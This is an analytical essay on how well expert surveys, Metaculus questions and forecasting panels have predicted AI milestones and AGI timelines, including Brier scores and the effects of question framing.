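Alexander concluded that the 2016 forecasts were, on the whole, "just right", counting six tasks that came earlier than the experts expected and six that came later. His full table has six early, two on time and eight late. Of the late tasks, AI had done three, each up to a year late, and five were still overdue: Angry Birds, laundry, phone banking, the strategy game StarCraft and a test of learning Atari games quickly. This is still a good result for forecasts made before modern language models existed.

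Levermore (2023) scored the same forecasts a few months earlier, using the *Brier score*. For each task, it squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the task was done and 0 if it wasn't, and then averages the results:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The experts' forecasts scored 0.21, on a scale where perfect forecasts score 0 and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Levermore estimates that they had expected AI to do about nine of the tasks by then, and it had done ten. Lengthening or shortening all their predicted waits by a factor of 1.5 made the score worse, so the experts seem to have judged the overall speed of progress well.

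The experts were less good at judging which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task the same 31% chance, the share that AI actually did, would also have scored 0.21. This comparison helps separate skill at predicting which tasks AI would do from skill at predicting how many, but it isn't a fair test of the experts because nobody knew that share in 2016. The experts gave eight tasks at least an even chance, and AI did four of those, compared with six of the other 24. A random ordering would do at least this well about one time in five.

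Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. Some of the games may be overdue because few people were working on them. The survey asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year if it chose to, so nobody can easily tell whether Google could have mastered Angry Birds by 2020 if it had made this a priority.

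Judges can disagree about whether AI has done a task. *atari early*, a post by the survey's organizers, counts professional-level play at Atari games as a milestone reached well before the survey's forecast date of 2026. In 2023, Alexander and Levermore both listed it as not yet reached.

The experts' forecast for mathematics now looks far too late, and it may turn out to be their largest error. In 2016 they expected that AI would not prove theorems worthy of top journals until 2066. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026. One proof may not be enough to meet the milestone, which also requires AI to come up with the theorems.

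"Just right" therefore reasonably described the overall pace up to 2023, but not the order in which AI mastered the tasks. A better test is now possible because 28 of the 32 median dates forecast in 2016 are 2026 or earlier.

### Forecasts of things that had already happened

The 2022 survey did much worse. Its respondents predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although it had already done so in 2019. They also predicted that AI would write simple Python programs by 2025, which it had been doing since 2021. Three months after the survey, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did five more of the tasks, according to the judges. The respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

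Alexander reports that nine of the 32 tasks came earlier than the 2022 group of experts expected and none came later. No task could have been late yet, because he wrote in 2023 and the earliest median date for any task was 2024. But the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. If their probabilities were sound, there should have been at most about three such surprises among the 32 tasks, so the forecasts were poor.

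Alexander suggests that the two groups may have been following the same habit. People may say "about six years" whenever a problem sounds hard but solvable. If AI solves the problem in 2022, someone who said this in 2016 looks brilliant, while someone who says it in 2022 looks foolish. In the six years between the surveys, the median task's forecast date moved three years later. ITER's deuterium-tritium experiments slipped at the same rate, half a year per year, but the AI forecasts moved later while AI was doing the tasks earlier than predicted.

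If Alexander is right, the 2016 forecasts succeeded partly by luck. The habit doesn't explain everything, since the 2022 group moved the dates for theorems and bestselling novels much closer. But it is a reason to judge forecasters on predictions made at several different times before trusting them.

### One survey, two dates

 Grace's surveys also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate question asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. These are the median years for a 50% chance:

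| Survey | HLMI | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Researchers put HLMI decades before the automation of every occupation, which makes little sense. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. HLMI should therefore come at the same time or later. One possible reason for the discrepancy is that the occupation question followed a list of specific jobs, which may have reminded people how hard some of them are to automate.

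Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Levermore quotes an example from the organizers of the 2016 survey. When they asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, the median answer was 40 years away, but when they asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%.

The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the survey's fourth round. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About 10% of the researchers it contacted replied, and the analysis used 1,580 responses. The organizers think people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey samples from.

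The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. All three changes between rounds, including a small one in 2022, brought the date closer. If forecasters can expect their next revision to go in the same direction, they should revise their forecasts now. But three changes in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time by chance, so the pattern is weak evidence that the 2024 date is still too late.

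Eight years of progress in AI moved the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 19 years, while switching to the other question in the 2024 survey moves it by 56 years. Anyone who quotes a date from these surveys without the question omits the more important information.

A much smaller poll shows how much researchers now disagree about AGI itself. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. About 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. Yet 52% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must have held that view while also believing that AGI already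 existed or would arrive within five years.

### Metaculus's two questions

On the forecasting site Metaculus, people earn points for accurate predictions, and each question has written criteria. Its two most popular AI questions are about systems that pass a list of tests. For "weakly general AI", one system has to do well on the SAT (a US university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play a video game. For the harder question, it has to give expert-level answers on many subjects, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a physical model. For both, it also has to pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges.

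According to Alexander, the forecast for the easier question started at 2055, dropped to 2033 after GPT-3 came out, and rose most of the way back. It then fell sharply in April 2022, just after Google published results for PaLM, a larger language model. Some forecasters said the results confirmed that more computing power would keep improving AI, but others thought the site's forecast should already have accounted for this.

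In July 2026, Metaculus's median forecasts were August 2028 for the easier AGI question and October 2032 for the harder one. The median for the easier question had moved later over the previous few years, while AI benchmark scores rose sharply.

Part of the reason may be that time had passed without AGI arriving, which makes a median forecast later. A forecaster who spread the probability of its arrival evenly over the ten years from the start of 2023 would have had a median at the end of 2027. By mid-2026, that median would have moved to autumn 2029 without any bad news about AI.

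The criteria require one system to pass every test, so better scores in mathematics don't help much if the system still fails the video game or the Turing test. Someone also has to run the tests on a suitable system, and AI companies have little reason to do so.

Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts beat Laplace's rule, which uses only how often something has happened before, by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points, about 70% as much, on those about AI. The advantage may be smaller because AI is harder to forecast or because Metaculus chose harder questions about it.

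### Too slow and too fast

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and compares their forecasts with those of *superforecasters*, people with excellent records on other questions. In June 2026 it published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which gave a median date for AGI of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters. Both groups were forecasting a demanding kind of AGI, one better than the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

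These dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave this a median probability of 80%, so a median date of 2050 means only about a 40% chance of AGI by then (half of 80%). Without the assumption, the median date would be later.

The institute also found that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If experts are making the same error about when AGI will arrive, the 2050 forecast is too late.

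The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, by contrast, overestimated the pace of progress. When the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and it later put the figure closer to 75%. This was a self-assessment, but the result was unfavourable to the project, and few forecasters publish predictions that are so easy to check.

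The correction to the date is fairly small. If the scenario had AI automating coding in April 2027, two years after its publication, progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would delay this to May 2028, and progress at 75% would delay it to December 2027. In November 2026 the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a rapid cycle in which AI systems build better AI systems.

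A grade for 2025 doesn't test the scenario's prediction that AI will soon speed up its own development, because someone could have predicted 2025 well just by extending existing trends. The experts and the AI Futures Project differ by about two decades on when AGI will arrive, far more than either group's error on recent progress can explain. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about what happens after the milestones scored so far.

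### Does skill at milestones carry over?

There is some evidence that people who forecast well on one topic also do well on others. But Levermore found no evidence either way on whether good short-term forecasters are also good at long-term forecasts.

Adjusting the forecast date for AGI by the error in milestone forecasts can give absurd results. The experts surveyed in 2022 expected the five tasks that ChatGPT soon did to take an average of 6.6 years, about 26 times the actual wait of three months. Their median forecast put HLMI 37 years away, and dividing that by 26 would have put it around the end of 2023. The correction fails because it uses only tasks that AI did almost immediately and ignores the many it hadn't yet done.

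Forecasters may not base their dates for AGI on their views about milestones. When Muehlhauser persuaded people to change one part of their reasoning, such as how to extrapolate past progress, their date for HLMI rarely moved. He suspected that the same might be true of his own forecasts.

The 2016 survey could provide a first test, because the same researchers answered questions about tasks and about HLMI. Someone could check which of them forecast the tasks best and what dates they gave for HLMI. The comparison would be noisy because each researcher saw only some of the tasks, and as few as 24 people answered about some of them. It also wouldn't show whether the better forecasters were right about HLMI.

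A forecasting record would be more convincing if it included goals broader than a single task but short of AGI, such as an AI system working as a remote employee for three months. Organizers would fix the criteria and judges in advance, and forecasters would give probabilities for these goals at the same time as for tasks due within a year or two. If the people who forecast the tasks most accurately also did best on the broader goals five or ten years later, their dates for AGI would deserve more weight.

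In a decade of rapid progress, someone who expects everything early will beat more cautious forecasters on both tasks and broad goals, so a good record may reflect a general tendency to say "soon" rather than skill. Better evidence of skill would be having expected AI to master essays quickly and laundry slowly, then forecasting the next set of tasks equally well.
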